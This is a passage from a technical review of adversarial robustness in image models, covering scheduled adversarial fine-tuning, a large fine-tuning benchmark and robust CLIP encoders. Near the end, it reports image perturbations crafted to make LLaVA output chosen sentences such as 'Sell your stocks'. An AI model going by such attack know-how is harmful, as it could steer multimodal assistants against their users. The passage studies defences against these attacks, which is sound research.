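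On that case, the schedule raised clean accuracy from 7.7% to 73.8% and robust accuracy from 4.8% to 32.0%. Averaged over the six checkpoints, the results (clean and robust accuracy) were:

| Dataset | Constant, 4/255 | Scheduled, 4/255 | Constant, 8/255 | Scheduled, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 6.4 / 3.5 | 69.2 / 29.8 | 2.6 / 1.8 | 64.8 / 20.5 |
| Cars | 25.7 / 14.2 | 82.4 / 45.3 | 4.7 / 2.5 | 77.3 / 28.5 |
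| CUB-200 | 47.2 / 23.6 | 77.4 / 34.6 | 19.5 / 5.3 | 70.2 / 17.4 |
| Stanford Dogs | 46.0 / 18.8 | 70.8 / 21.5 | 20.0 / 5.7 | 59.0 / 8.6 |
| Caltech-256 | 65.4 / 43.0 | 81.0 / 48.9 | 50.4 / 25.7 | 75.5 / 33.6 |

With the schedule, clean accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of checkpoint and dataset at both budgets, but robust accuracy did not always rise. At 4/255, the constant budget gave higher robust accuracy in nine of the 30, all on Caltech-256, the birds or the dogs, where the models had learned the task without the schedule. The schedule therefore helps mainly when training would otherwise fail. Where training already worked, it shifted the trade-off towards clean accuracy.

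The schedule also reverses the ranking of the CLIP and ImageNet models. With a constant budget of 4/255, the CLIP ViT averaged 5.7% robust accuracy over the five datasets and the ImageNet ViT 16.9%, the same order that Hua and colleagues had found. With the schedule, the CLIP ViT reached 39.1% and the ImageNet ViT 22.7%. CLIP's features were apparently a good starting point, but fine-tuning with a constant budget failed to make good use of them. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares types of pretraining on a much larger scale.

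Ablations with a Swin model on the Cars dataset show which parts of the schedule matter. The target perturbation budget is 4/255, and the last column gives accuracy averaged over perturbation sizes.

| Ordinary fine-tuning until epoch (T₁) | Full budget from epoch (T₂) | Clean | Robust | Expected robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.2 | 31.9 | 45.9 |
| 0 | 50 | 82.3 | 40.3 | 64.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1 | 48.6 | 66.6 |
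| 12 | 12 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 30 | 83.0 | 47.3 | 67.1 |
| 12 | 37 | 84.7 | 43.2 | 66.4 |
| 12 | 50 | 84.8 | 35.8 | 63.3 |
| 25 | 50 | 84.3 | 24.8 | 57.5 |

The gradual increase in the attack budget is essential. A model that jumped from no attack to the full budget at epoch 12 lost everything it had learned and did not recover. The initial clean phase is less important, since a slow increase from the first epoch gave most of the benefit. Longer training at the full budget improved robustness. Reaching the full budget at epoch 30 instead of the default 37 raised robust accuracy by four points and lowered clean accuracy by less than two.

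Ngnawé and colleagues tested two other ways of varying the budget. Drawing it at random for each epoch gave only 30.1% clean and 7.9% robust accuracy for Swin on Aircraft, probably because large attacks still came too early. An automatic version waits until validation accuracy levels off, then increases the budget until training ends. It reached 73.3% clean and 29.4% robust accuracy, close to the results of the hand-set schedule.

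To explain why the order matters even though both procedures end with the same objective, the researchers point to the conflict that Xu and colleagues found between clean and adversarial gradients. In the researchers' own plots for Cars, the run with a constant budget barely reduced the adversarial loss during the first 20 epochs. The scheduled run first reached a low clean loss, then reduced the adversarial loss with little increase in the clean loss. The two runs appear to settle in different local minima, but nobody has a theory that predicts this.

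### Expected robustness

The last column of the ablation table uses a measure that Ngnawé and colleagues introduced for comparing models with different trade-offs. Expected robustness is the average accuracy over all perturbation budgets from zero to the target:

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_g} \int_0^{\varepsilon_g} \mathrm{Acc}_\varepsilon(f)\, d\varepsilon$$

Here, Acc_ε(f) is the accuracy of model f against an attacker with a budget of ε. In practice, they measure accuracy in steps of 1/255 and join the points with straight lines. As an example with coarser steps, suppose a model's accuracy is 80% on clean images, 60% at 2/255 and 30% at 4/255. The average is (80 + 60)/2 = 70% over the first half of the range and (60 + 30)/2 = 45% over the second. Expected robustness is the mean of the two, 57.5%.

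By this measure, the schedule beat the constant budget in all 30 combinations at both target budgets. However, the measure favours methods that raise clean accuracy. For ConvNeXt on Stanford Dogs at 4/255, the schedule increased expected robustness from 50.6% to 53.2% while robust accuracy fell from 31.6% to 26.3%. Anyone who expects a mixture of unaltered and mildly altered images may prefer the scheduled model. An attacker who can use the full budget has little reason to use less, so the five-point loss in robust accuracy probably matters more for a system under deliberate attack. The researchers note that users can replace the uniform average with a distribution that fits the threat they face.

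Nearly all of these accuracies come from a ten-step attack, which can be too weak. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a model fine-tuned from the robust checkpoint scored 19.8% on Stanford Dogs under ten-step PGD but only 12.3% under AutoAttack. Ngnawé and colleagues used a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and they checked Swin on Aircraft and Cars with AutoAttack. The scheduled models' accuracy dropped by at most 1.2 points in that check, and on Aircraft, for example, it went from 32.0% to 31.4%. This is reassuring for Swin, but they report no AutoAttack results for the CLIP models, which showed some of the largest gains.

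### Standard and robust checkpoints under the same schedule

The same team also fine-tuned robust checkpoints, which allows a direct comparison. These are the results on Aircraft at 4/255.

| Architecture | Standard, constant | Standard, scheduled | Robust, constant | Robust, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 6.4 / 2.8 | 58.6 / 13.2 | 63.0 / 43.3 | 63.5 / 34.8 |
| Swin | 7.7 / 4.8 | 73.8 / 32.0 | 74.0 / 56.5 | 77.2 / 49.9 |
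| ConvNeXt | 7.6 / 4.5 | 78.4 / 38.0 | 78.3 / 62.0 | 80.2 / 49.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 8.4 / 2.9 | 53.1 / 11.1 | 63.1 / 41.8 | 66.5 / 36.2 |

For Swin and ConvNeXt, the schedule closes the gap in clean accuracy. In robust accuracy, every standard checkpoint remains 24 to 31 points behind the robust one with a constant budget. The Swin pair is especially informative because both versions were pretrained on the same ImageNet data, whereas the standard ConvNeXt had a larger pretraining set than the robust one. Robust checkpoints don't need the schedule. On Aircraft, it lowered their robust accuracy by 6 to 12 points and raised their clean accuracy slightly.

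The gap is smaller on Caltech-256, where the scheduled standard ConvNeXt has 61.5% robust accuracy and the robust one with a constant budget has 67.1%. The standard model's expected robustness is marginally higher because its clean accuracy is four points better. For the ViT and the ResNet-50, the robust checkpoint leads by 14 to 16 points.

Some of the remaining deficit may come from the training procedure rather than the checkpoint. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a standard ResNet-50 on the bird dataset with a constant perturbation budget of 8/255 and got 53.3% clean and 19.7% robust accuracy. With the same architecture, dataset and budget, Ngnawé and colleagues later got 30.9% clean and 8.3% robust accuracy when the budget was constant, and 59.5% and 8.7% with their schedule. Liu and colleagues' constant-budget baseline was about twice as robust as Ngnawé and colleagues' scheduled model.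 Results on Stanford Dogs show the same pattern.

Several differences could explain this. Liu and colleagues trained for 60 epochs with a different optimizer, and the two standard checkpoints may not be the same. Ngnawé and colleagues chose the learning rate by clean accuracy, and only for the constant budget. Constant budgets failed less severely in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and a standard ResNet-50 can exceed 8.7% on this task.

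### A limit on lost clean accuracy

In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) decided in advance how much clean accuracy a deployed system could lose, then looked for the most robust model within that limit.

Their systems find out where a photograph was taken by comparing it with a database of images whose locations are known. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, called a descriptor, and returns the database images with the nearest descriptors. Performance is the share of photographs whose nearest match shows the right place. The team started from two published models, SuperVLAD and BoQ, built on DINOv2, a standard backbone trained on unlabelled images. An attacker who altered the photograph with a budget of just 1/255 reduced both models to 0.2% or less on all four test sets.

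Plain adversarial training kept the models' original loss on clean images and added a ranking loss, which requires an attacked photograph to stay closer to another image of the same place than to images of other places. The first epoch used only clean images, and the attack budget then rose gradually to the full 4/255 over the next five epochs. With this training, no version of either model met the limit of losing at most five points of clean accuracy on the validation set. After three epochs, SuperVLAD had already lost 9.5 points and BoQ 6.9.

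The alternative added one more term, an anchor:

$$\left\| f_\theta(x') - f_0(x) \right\|_2^2$$

Here f₀ is the frozen original model, x the clean photograph and x′ the attacked one. The anchor trains the new model to give the attacked photograph the features the original model gave the clean one, which rewards robustness and discourages drift from the original model. The researchers also replaced the ranking loss with a smoother one. Within the five-point limit, SuperVLAD now reached 47.3% and BoQ 55.3%, averaged over attacks at 2/255 and 4/255.

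The new method worked because of the anchor. A variant without it lost 11.1 points of clean accuracy at its most robust stage and again had no version within the limit. Feature penalties had failed for Liu and colleagues, but their penalty compared how the old and new models represented the same attacked image. The anchor's target is the old model's descriptor of the clean image, which no attack can change. The old descriptors were a sensible target because these models were originally trained for place recognition too, but they might be a poor one for a model that has to learn new classes.

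Without the limit, plain adversarial training was stronger against large attacks. On the test sets, SuperVLAD with the anchor averaged 71.9% on clean images, 46.1% at 2/255 and 22.8% at 4/255, while plain adversarial training averaged 61.7%, 46.4% and 32.0%. The five-point limit did not hold outside the validation data. The original SuperVLAD averaged 84.2% on clean test images, so the anchored version lost about 12 points. Both anchored models lost between 17 and 24 points on the two test sets with the largest changes in season and lighting.

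Kira and colleagues found no sign of gradient masking in SuperVLAD. Using five times as many attack steps changed nothing, and a very large attack reduced accuracy to zero. They did not try gradient-free attacks. They also had no robust version of either model to start from, so the experiment shows that a standard checkpoint can gain useful robustness, but not how much more robust the final model would have been if they had started from a robust checkpoint.

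### What remains of "indispensable"

A robust model does not require robust pretraining. The standard ResNet-50 of Liu and colleagues already had 39.9% robust accuracy on Caltech-256, and gradually increasing the perturbation budget makes even Aircraft learnable from a standard checkpoint.

A robust checkpoint comes closer to being needed when the backbone stays frozen. In experiments by Hua and colleagues, adversarial linear probing never reached 2% robust accuracy on standard checkpoints, but on robust ones it was sometimes the best method. This is consistent with the bound for linear predictors when attacks barely change the features. Freezing only part of the backbone can be just as harmful. In short trials by Kira and colleagues, freezing four or eight of DINOv2's blocks left at most 0.15% accuracy under attack, compared with 35.4% when the whole network was trainable. Whether LoRA,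 adapters and similar methods need a robust checkpoint is still open, because Hua and colleagues trained them at the full attack budget from the first step, and Ngnawé and colleagues leave combining them with a budget schedule to future work.

A robust checkpoint also gives the highest robust accuracy in nearly every comparison that holds the architecture and pretraining data fixed, often by a wide margin. But practitioners can choose a standard checkpoint pretrained on much more data, and on at least one task this worked better than adversarial pretraining on ImageNet. On Cars at 4/255, Ngnawé and colleagues' most robust result from a robust checkpoint was 86.1% clean and 68.4% robust accuracy, with a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet. A standard ConvNeXt from CLIP, pretrained on roughly 1,500 times as many images and fine-tuned with the schedule, reached 90.9% and 74.1%. On Aircraft, however,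 it trailed the robust ConvNeXt by 11 points.

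## A benchmark of 1,440 fine-tuning configurations

The result on Cars suggests that a larger pretraining set can outweigh adversarial pretraining. *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, provides a broader comparison of 35 standard and five robust backbones. The researchers fine-tuned each backbone on six small datasets with two losses and three protocols, for a total of 1,440 configurations.

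The datasets are Caltech101 (general objects), Aircraft, Flowers, Pets, Cars and Land Use (satellite images), each with 1,020 to 6,922 training images. The two losses are classic adversarial training (the objective of Mądry and colleagues) and TRADES with β = 1. Both use ten-step attacks with a constant ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The protocols are full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for 5 epochs, and linear probing for 50 epochs.

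The researchers tested every model on clean images, on images with common corruptions such as blur or snow, and on images altered by ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norm-bounded attacks. Training included only ℓ∞ attacks, so most of the tests measure how well robustness extends to other kinds of perturbation.

### Borda and sum scores

Six datasets and five test conditions give 30 tests. Within each protocol, the benchmark ranks 80 combinations of backbone and loss in two ways. The sum score adds up a model's 30 accuracies, so the maximum is 30. The Borda score ranks the models on each test and gives each one a point for every place above last. With 80 models and no ties, first place earns 79 points, and the maximum over 30 tests is 2,370.

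The two scores can disagree, as in this invented example with three models and two tests:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Sum score | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 1.20 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| B | 70% | 32% | 1.02 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| C | 60% | 31% | 0.91 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Model A has the highest sum score because of its large lead on clean images. Model B has the highest Borda score because a one-point lead under attack counts as much as a twenty-point lead.

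### The main rankings

| Protocol | Highest Borda score | Highest sum score | Best Borda ranks of robust backbones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 50 epochs | Standard ConvNeXt-Base, TRADES (2,281) | The same model (19.79) | 9th |
| Full fine-tuning, 5 epochs | Robust ConvNeXt-Tiny, TRADES (1,987) | Robust ConvNeXt-Tiny, classic (7.73) | 1st to 4th |
| Linear probing, 50 epochs | Robust DeiT-Small, classic (1,889) | The same model (9.13) | 1st to 8th |

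The top-scoring configuration after 50 epochs was a ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network, with TRADES and supervised pretraining on ImageNet-22k, which is about ten times the size of ImageNet-1k. Its sum score of 19.79 corresponds to an average accuracy of 66% over the 30 tests. The best robust backbone, also a ConvNeXt-Base with TRADES, scored 16.63, or 55%.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* reports that the winning score is 61% higher than the best 5-epoch score and 53% higher than the best linear-probing score, but both percentages use the wrong base. The best 5-epoch score, 7.73, is 61% lower than the winning 50-epoch score, 19.79, so the winning score is 156% higher. It is 117% higher than the best linear-probing score. Longer full fine-tuning therefore helped considerably more than the paper's percentages suggest.

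### Why short fine-tuning favours robust backbones

Five epochs is very little training with a batch size of 1,042. That is more than the whole Flowers training set, so each epoch on Flowers had one weight update, and each epoch on Cars, the largest dataset, had about seven. The 5-epoch protocol therefore allowed roughly 5 to 35 updates, and the 50-epoch protocol ten times as many. A robust backbone already resists some attacks, whereas a standard one has to learn to in those few updates. Five epochs is also shorter than the learning delays that Ngnawé and colleagues found on Caltech-256, Cars and Aircraft at the same constant budget.

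The Borda score also exaggerates the robust backbones' lead in the two restricted protocols. Robust backbones rank first and third by sum score after five epochs, with a standard Swin-Base second at 7.27. They rank first and fifth by sum score in linear probing.

A linear probing result shows how this can happen. EfficientNet-B0, a small standard network, ranks tenth by Borda score with TRADES, just above Swin-Base. Its sum score is 0.54, compared with 8.00 for Swin-Base and roughly 0.55 for random guessing, given the number of classes in each dataset. EfficientNet-B0 probably ranks this high because most standard linear probes have almost no accuracy under attack, so chance-level accuracy of 1% to 5%, which attacks don't reduce, is enough to beat them on the 18 attacked tests. Swin-Base's far higher accuracy on clean and corrupted images can't make up for this in the Borda score.

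Tuning may have affected the rankings too. The researchers spent 140 minutes per configuration searching for good learning rates and other settings, so slower models had fewer trials. This may explain why the robust ConvNeXt-Base scored only 3.39 in linear probing with TRADES, compared with 7.57 for the robust ConvNeXt-Tiny. The researchers defend the equal time limit as closer to what practitioners face, but it means a large model may have scored low because its settings were poorly tuned rather than because its features were poor.

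### Separating robustness from pretraining data

After 50 epochs, eight configurations ranked above the best robust one, and all eight used pretraining data beyond ImageNet-1k. Five used ImageNet-22k or a 12,000-class subset of it, two used captioned images from the web, and one used ImageNet-22k without labels. All five robust models were pretrained only on ImageNet-1k, and the robust ConvNeXt-Base ranked first by both scores among models with that limit.

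Comparing standard and robust versions of the same architecture removes much of this difference in data. These are the sum scores after 50 epochs, with ImageNet-1k pretraining throughout:

| Architecture | TRADES, standard | TRADES, robust | Classic, standard | Classic, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 16.4 | 16.6 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 15.6 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 10.6 |
| ViT-Base | 12.5 | 9.3 | 11.3 | 7.7 |
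| DeiT-Small | 6.9 | 13.2 | 8.4 | 11.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 8.9 | 9.8 | 7.9 | 11.8 |

The robust version is ahead in five of the ten comparisons, and the averages are almost equal (11.9 for robust and 11.6 for standard). For ConvNeXt-Base with TRADES, adversarial pretraining raises the sum score by 0.2, which is too little to distinguish from chance with test sets of at most 1,000 images. Pretraining the standard version on ImageNet-22k instead of ImageNet-1k raises the score by 3.4. The winner's lead over the best robust backbone therefore comes mostly from its pretraining data.

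Even these pairs differ in more than robustness. Singh and colleagues, who supplied four of the robust backbones, start adversarial training from a trained standard model instead of random weights. In an early test with ConvNeXt-Tiny, this raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 64.0% to 69.4% and robust accuracy from 37.1% to 41.6%. The robust versions have therefore had extra training on the same images, and "robust pretraining" here mostly means adding robustness to a standard checkpoint before publishing it.

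The benchmark's advice on choosing a loss has a similar problem, because the effect of switching losses can't be separated from the effect of using TRADES. The researchers conclude that switching losses between pretraining and fine-tuning can help, since the best robust configuration did so on five of the six datasets. However, all five robust backbones come from classic adversarial training, so switching always means using TRADES, which also did better overall for standard backbones. The paper gives a p-value of 0.041, but if both losses were equally likely to win, five or more wins out of six would occur about 11% of the time.

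### Do general features and robustness compete?

The researchers also compared medium-sized backbones (25 to 30 million parameters) with large ones (80 to 90 million). They measured the gain in average Borda score as

$$\frac{\text{large} - \text{medium}}{(\text{large} + \text{medium})/2}$$

After 50 epochs, the gain was 12% for robust pretraining, 43% for supervised pretraining and 80% for self-supervised pretraining on images alone. The paper suggests that robust pretraining gains less because it must produce both general-purpose features and robustness, while the usual workflow leaves specialization until later. It also offers a simpler explanation, that medium-sized robust backbones already do well, so they have less room to improve.

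The 80% figure seems to result from a labelling error. The paper's list of backbones correctly classes DINO, a self-supervised ViT-Base, as large, but its ranking table labels it medium. DINO scored poorly, so counting it as medium lowers the medium average and raises the apparent gain. Recalculating from the published scores gives a gain of 80% with DINO as medium and about 43% with it as large. The corrected gain is the same as for supervised pretraining.

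The 12% for robust pretraining follows from the ranking table, but it averages very different results from five backbones. From ConvNeXt-Tiny to ConvNeXt-Base, the average Borda score over the two losses rises by 32% for the robust versions and by 13% for the standard versions with the same pretraining data. From DeiT-Small to ViT-Base, it falls by 25% for the robust versions and rises by 44% for the standard ones. The low overall figure therefore depends heavily on one disappointing checkpoint, the robust ViT-Base. It may have inferior features, or the time limit may have left it with poor settings.

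If general features and robustness competed strongly in pretraining, robust backbones should usually perform worse than standard ones after enough fine-tuning. ViT-Base and ConvNeXt-Tiny fit that prediction, but DeiT-Small and ResNet-50 contradict it. Salman and colleagues' finding that robust ImageNet checkpoints often transfer better on clean images also counts against it. The benchmark doesn't test the conjecture directly, because that would require varying only the strength of adversarial pretraining.

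### Attacked images alone

Two of the five test conditions, clean images and common corruptions, involve no attacker. A standard backbone could therefore rank highly overall without being the most robust under attack. The paper does not rank backbones on attacks alone and refers readers to the project's code repository for the separate accuracies, but its total scores limit how much such a ranking could differ from the overall one.

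The winner's Borda score is 89 points below the maximum of 2,370. Even if it lost all 89 points on the 18 attacked tests, its average position there would be about sixth out of 80. It also leads the best robust backbone by 3.16 in sum score. The robust backbone could be ahead on attacked images overall only if the winner led by an average of more than 26 percentage points on the 12 clean and corrupted tests. That is possible, but would be a surprisingly large gap between two networks of the same architecture and size.

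The published scores are much weaker evidence about performance under ℓ∞ attacks, the kind used in training and in most other studies. Only six of the 30 tests use them, so the winner could rank as low as about 16th on average in those six and still have the same Borda score. The best robust backbone would be ahead on these six tests if it trailed by an average of just over 13 points on the other 24. A user who cares only about ℓ∞ attacks therefore can't conclude from the overall ranking that the standard backbone is better.

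The attacks may also be weaker than usual. According to the appendix, the evaluation cycles through the available attacks from one image to the next. If it applies only one of AutoAttack's four attacks to each image, the benchmark overestimates robust accuracy. The overestimate would be largest for models with gradient masking, so it could change the ranking.

### Agreement with the smaller experiments

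The benchmark results match those of the smaller experiments when fine-tuning can change little of the model. Hua and colleagues found that linear probing needs a robust checkpoint, and the robust DeiT-Small scored 9.13 here, while its standard counterpart scored 1.71 under the same loss. The results appear to conflict for longer full fine-tuning, but there the earlier studies mostly compared robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, while this benchmark gives those attacks a fifth of the weight and includes standard backbones with much more pretraining data.

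The fine-tuning procedure probably explains part of the remaining difference. In the experiments of Ngnawé and colleagues, a standard ConvNeXt from CLIP reached only 3.1% clean accuracy on Aircraft and 2.8% on Cars after classic adversarial training with a constant budget of 4/255. In the benchmark, a CLIP ConvNeXt fine-tuned with TRADES at the same constant budget had the second-highest sum score, 19.40. It almost certainly learned at least one of the two datasets, because if it had failed on both, it would have needed about 97% accuracy on every other test, including those under attack, to reach that score.

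TRADES may have helped because its clean-image term lets the model learn the task before it can withstand the attack. The benchmark also tuned separate learning rates for the backbone and the output layer, whereas Hua and colleagues used one rate for the whole network. Even without a budget schedule, either change could reduce the disadvantage of starting from a standard checkpoint, but the benchmark did not test them separately.

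## Web-scale training runs: robustness from the start or added afterwards

All five robust backbones in the benchmark were pretrained on ImageNet-1k, so their results can't show what adversarial pretraining would achieve with web-scale data. Robust versions of CLIP give a better idea. CLIP can classify images from a new dataset without any fine-tuning (zero-shot classification), and all its robustness must then come from the published checkpoint.

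For zero-shot classification, CLIP's text encoder turns a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", into a vector. CLIP then picks the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors, not their lengths, so an attacker only has to turn the image's vector towards that of the wrong phrase. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked OpenAI's original CLIP on 14 datasets with a budget of 2/255, and its accuracy fell to 0.1% or less on every one.

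### Making a finished CLIP robust

Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA, the first of the two main methods, in 2023. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), standard adversarial training destroys CLIP's zero-shot ability because it breaks the link between images and text. TeCoA keeps that link by using the text encoder's vectors for the 1,000 ImageNet class names as fixed targets. If φ is the image encoder, ψ(tₖ) the text vector for class k, and y the correct class of image x, the loss for one image is

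$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

This is the objective of Mądry and colleagues, with cosine similarities as the class scores.

Schlarmann and colleagues identify two weaknesses in TeCoA. It trains the image encoder only to match ImageNet's class names, so it can badly distort the features that CLIP needs for other classes. It also doesn't constrain the length of the image vectors. Doubling a vector's length doesn't affect zero-shot classification, but it can disrupt a larger system that uses the raw vector.

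Their alternative, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. It trains the new encoder φ to give an attacked image the same features that the original encoder φ₀ gave the clean image:

$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\| \phi(z) - \phi_0(x) \right\|_2^2$$

FARE uses this expression as its whole loss, while Kira and colleagues later used it as an anchor in place recognition. Because the attacker may also leave the image unchanged, a low loss means that the features of clean images have hardly moved either. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if an image's vector moves by some distance, its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most twice that distance divided by the vector's length. If a vector of length 10 moves by 0.5, no similarity changes by more than 0.1.

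Both methods take little compute. Schlarmann and colleagues trained each for two passes over ImageNet with ten attack steps, which took about 0.2% of the compute used in CLIP's original training. These settings also improved TeCoA. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that TeCoA's developers had used two attack steps and a perturbation budget of only 1/255.

FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is clean accuracy. With a training budget of 4/255, FARE averaged 61.1% on 13 datasets other than ImageNet, compared with 54.2% for TeCoA and 73.1% for the original CLIP. Under attack at 4/255, FARE led TeCoA by half a point, 32.4% to 31.9%. Nearly all of that lead comes from PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images on which FARE scored 50.2%, no better than guessing. Without PCAM, the averages are 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA.

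In *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, Fu and Zhang (2026) compare FARE and TeCoA on a smaller CLIP model with a perturbation budget of 1/255. On all nine datasets, FARE had higher clean accuracy and TeCoA had higher robust accuracy. On Cars, for example, FARE reached 38.7% clean and 6.8% robust accuracy, while TeCoA reached 20.9% and 8.8%. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026), however, finds TeCoA more robust on ImageNet and FARE more robust elsewhere. The evidence that FARE has better clean accuracy is therefore much more consistent than the evidence that it is more robust.

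### Attacks during pretraining

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, which shares two authors with the ΔCLIP paper, introduced AdvXL, a forerunner of ΔCLIP. AdvXL trained a very large vision transformer, ViT-g, on DataComp-1B. On ImageNet under AutoAttack, it beat the best earlier results by 11.4 points for ℓ∞ attacks, 14.2 for ℓ2 and 12.9 for ℓ1, although its training included only ℓ∞ attacks. The model and the dataset both grew, so the records don't show how much each contributed.

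ΔCLIP extends this approach to zero-shot classification by adding attacks to CLIP's contrastive training. Each image in a batch has one correct caption, and the other images' captions serve as wrong answers. These captions change with every batch and cover whatever people describe on the web, whereas TeCoA always uses the same 1,000 class names.

Wang and colleagues compared the encoders at a perturbation budget of 4/255, using the versions of TeCoA and FARE trained with that budget. Each cell gives clean and robust accuracy in per cent.

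| Dataset | OpenAI CLIP | TeCoA | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 / 0 | 74.9 / 42.5 | 70.8 / 35.4 | 74.8 / 60.0 |
| ImageNet-A (unusually hard photographs) | 77.5 / 0 | 19.8 / 3.0 | 23.7 / 2.6 | 46.1 / 21.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9 / 0 | 78.4 / 29.7 | 76.3 / 27.2 | 95.1 / 68.0 |
| Stanford Cars | 79.4 / 0 | 37.8 / 8.5 | 63.8 / 12.7 | 91.7 / 88.0 |
| Aircraft | 33.3 / 0 | 11.8 / 2.0 | 22.0 / 2.4 | 40.3 / 30.4 |
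| Flowers | 78.2 / 0 | 38.4 / 12.4 | 58.0 / 12.2 | 77.0 / 66.8 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 61.4 / 0 | 22.5 / 6.5 | 18.2 / 11.1 | 37.8 / 5.0 |

ΔCLIP was the most robust encoder on 14 of the 15 datasets tested. It led even on ImageNet, whose images TeCoA and FARE had trained on. The exception was EuroSAT, where FARE scored 11.1% under attack and ΔCLIP scored 5.0%. Neither encoder is useful there under attack, because EuroSAT has ten classes and always giving the same answer would score about 10%.

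Zero-shot robustness can replace robust fine-tuning on Cars but not on Aircraft. The most robust Cars model that Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned from a standard checkpoint reached 74.1% at 4/255. ΔCLIP reached 88.0% without fine-tuning on Cars, even though it faced longer attacks. On Aircraft, however, ΔCLIP reached only 30.4%, compared with the 62.0% that Ngnawé and colleagues reached by fine-tuning a robust ConvNeXt. Anyone with labelled aircraft photographs would still do much better by fine-tuning.

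Wang and colleagues describe ΔCLIP's clean accuracy as equal to or better than standard CLIP's. This is roughly true on most datasets, but not on EuroSAT or ImageNet-A. They attribute the gap on ImageNet-A to OpenAI's private training data. A standard CLIP trained on the public LAION-400M collection scores 46.5% on ImageNet-A, similar to ΔCLIP, which supports their explanation. But the same LAION model reaches 62.3% on EuroSAT, so OpenAI's data can't explain ΔCLIP's low score there.

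### Other differences between the encoders

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding attacks during pretraining, because ΔCLIP differs from TeCoA and FARE in several other ways:

- Its image encoder is a ViT-H, with roughly twice as many weights as their ViT-L.
- It uses images 336 pixels wide instead of 224.
- It learned from DataComp-1B, with machine-written captions for half of the training examples. TeCoA and FARE started from a CLIP trained on OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs.
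- Its training included a captioning loss, which helped both clean accuracy and robustness in early experiments.
- The last stage of its training used a budget of 8/255, twice theirs.

Training data alone can make a large difference to accuracy. The LAION model has the same ViT-L architecture as OpenAI's and had no adversarial training, yet it scores 89.6% on clean Cars images, while OpenAI's scores 77.9% at the same image size. Some of ΔCLIP's 88.0% accuracy under attack may therefore come from web data from which a model learns more about cars.

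The amount of adversarial training differs even more. ΔCLIP's run processed about 5.8 billion attacked images, while TeCoA and FARE each processed about 2.6 million. Wang and colleagues suspect that TeCoA and FARE overfit to ImageNet. If so, adversarial fine-tuning on more varied images might fix the problem without attacks from the beginning of pretraining. FARE needs no labels, so in principle it could use all of DataComp-1B. A fair test would apply FARE to a standard ViT-H CLIP trained on the same data as ΔCLIP, with a similar number of attacked images.

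*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes AdvFLYP, an example of this middle course. The method adversarially fine-tunes a pretrained CLIP model on image-text pairs from the web while keeping the model's features and predictions close to the original ones.

ΔCLIP's robust accuracies may also be somewhat too high, because Wang and colleagues used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks. Both follow gradients, and the gradient-free Square Attack was not run to check for gradient masking. Sampling error is a smaller concern because, with 1,000 test images, it is about three points either way, far less than ΔCLIP's 17.5-point lead over TeCoA on ImageNet.

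### LLaVA models with robust encoders

LLaVA is an open model that connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model so that it can describe images and answer questions about them. Its usual training recipe keeps the encoder frozen, so LLaVA inherits the encoder's weaknesses, and an attacker who alters the image can control the text LLaVA generates.

Because FARE preserves the original features, Schlarmann and colleagues could put their encoder into a finished LLaVA without retraining anything else. They then altered images to try to make LLaVA output six exact sentences, including "Sell your stocks" and one with a website link, using 25 images per sentence. All 150 attacks succeeded against OpenAI's encoder at 2/255, but none succeeded against the TeCoA and FARE encoders trained at 4/255, even at 4/255. Testing this properly took 10,000 steps per attack, since attacks with 500 steps were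 much less successful.

Wang and colleagues trained LLaVA with ΔCLIP as its encoder, then tested its captions on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, and its answers on VQAv2, a set of questions about images. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. Each cell gives the scores on clean images, at 4/255 and at 8/255.

| LLaVA's image encoder | COCO captions (CIDEr) | VQAv2 accuracy (%) |
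|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 121.7 / 4.4 / 2.6 | 71.5 / 0.3 / 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 94.0 / 41.1 / 25.0 | 61.8 / 31.3 / 22.4 |
| FARE | 106.8 / 52.8 / 30.4 | 66.4 / 30.5 / 20.7 |
| ΔCLIP | 120.1 / 100.1 / 76.4 | 74.8 / 59.6 / 41.1 |
| ΔCLIP, adversarial tuning at 4/255 | 116.6 / 104.4 / 79.8 | 73.8 / 64.9 / 43.9 |
| ΔCLIP, adversarial tuning at 8/255 | 108.6 / 95.4 / 81.3 | 69.5 / 61.0 / 52.4 |

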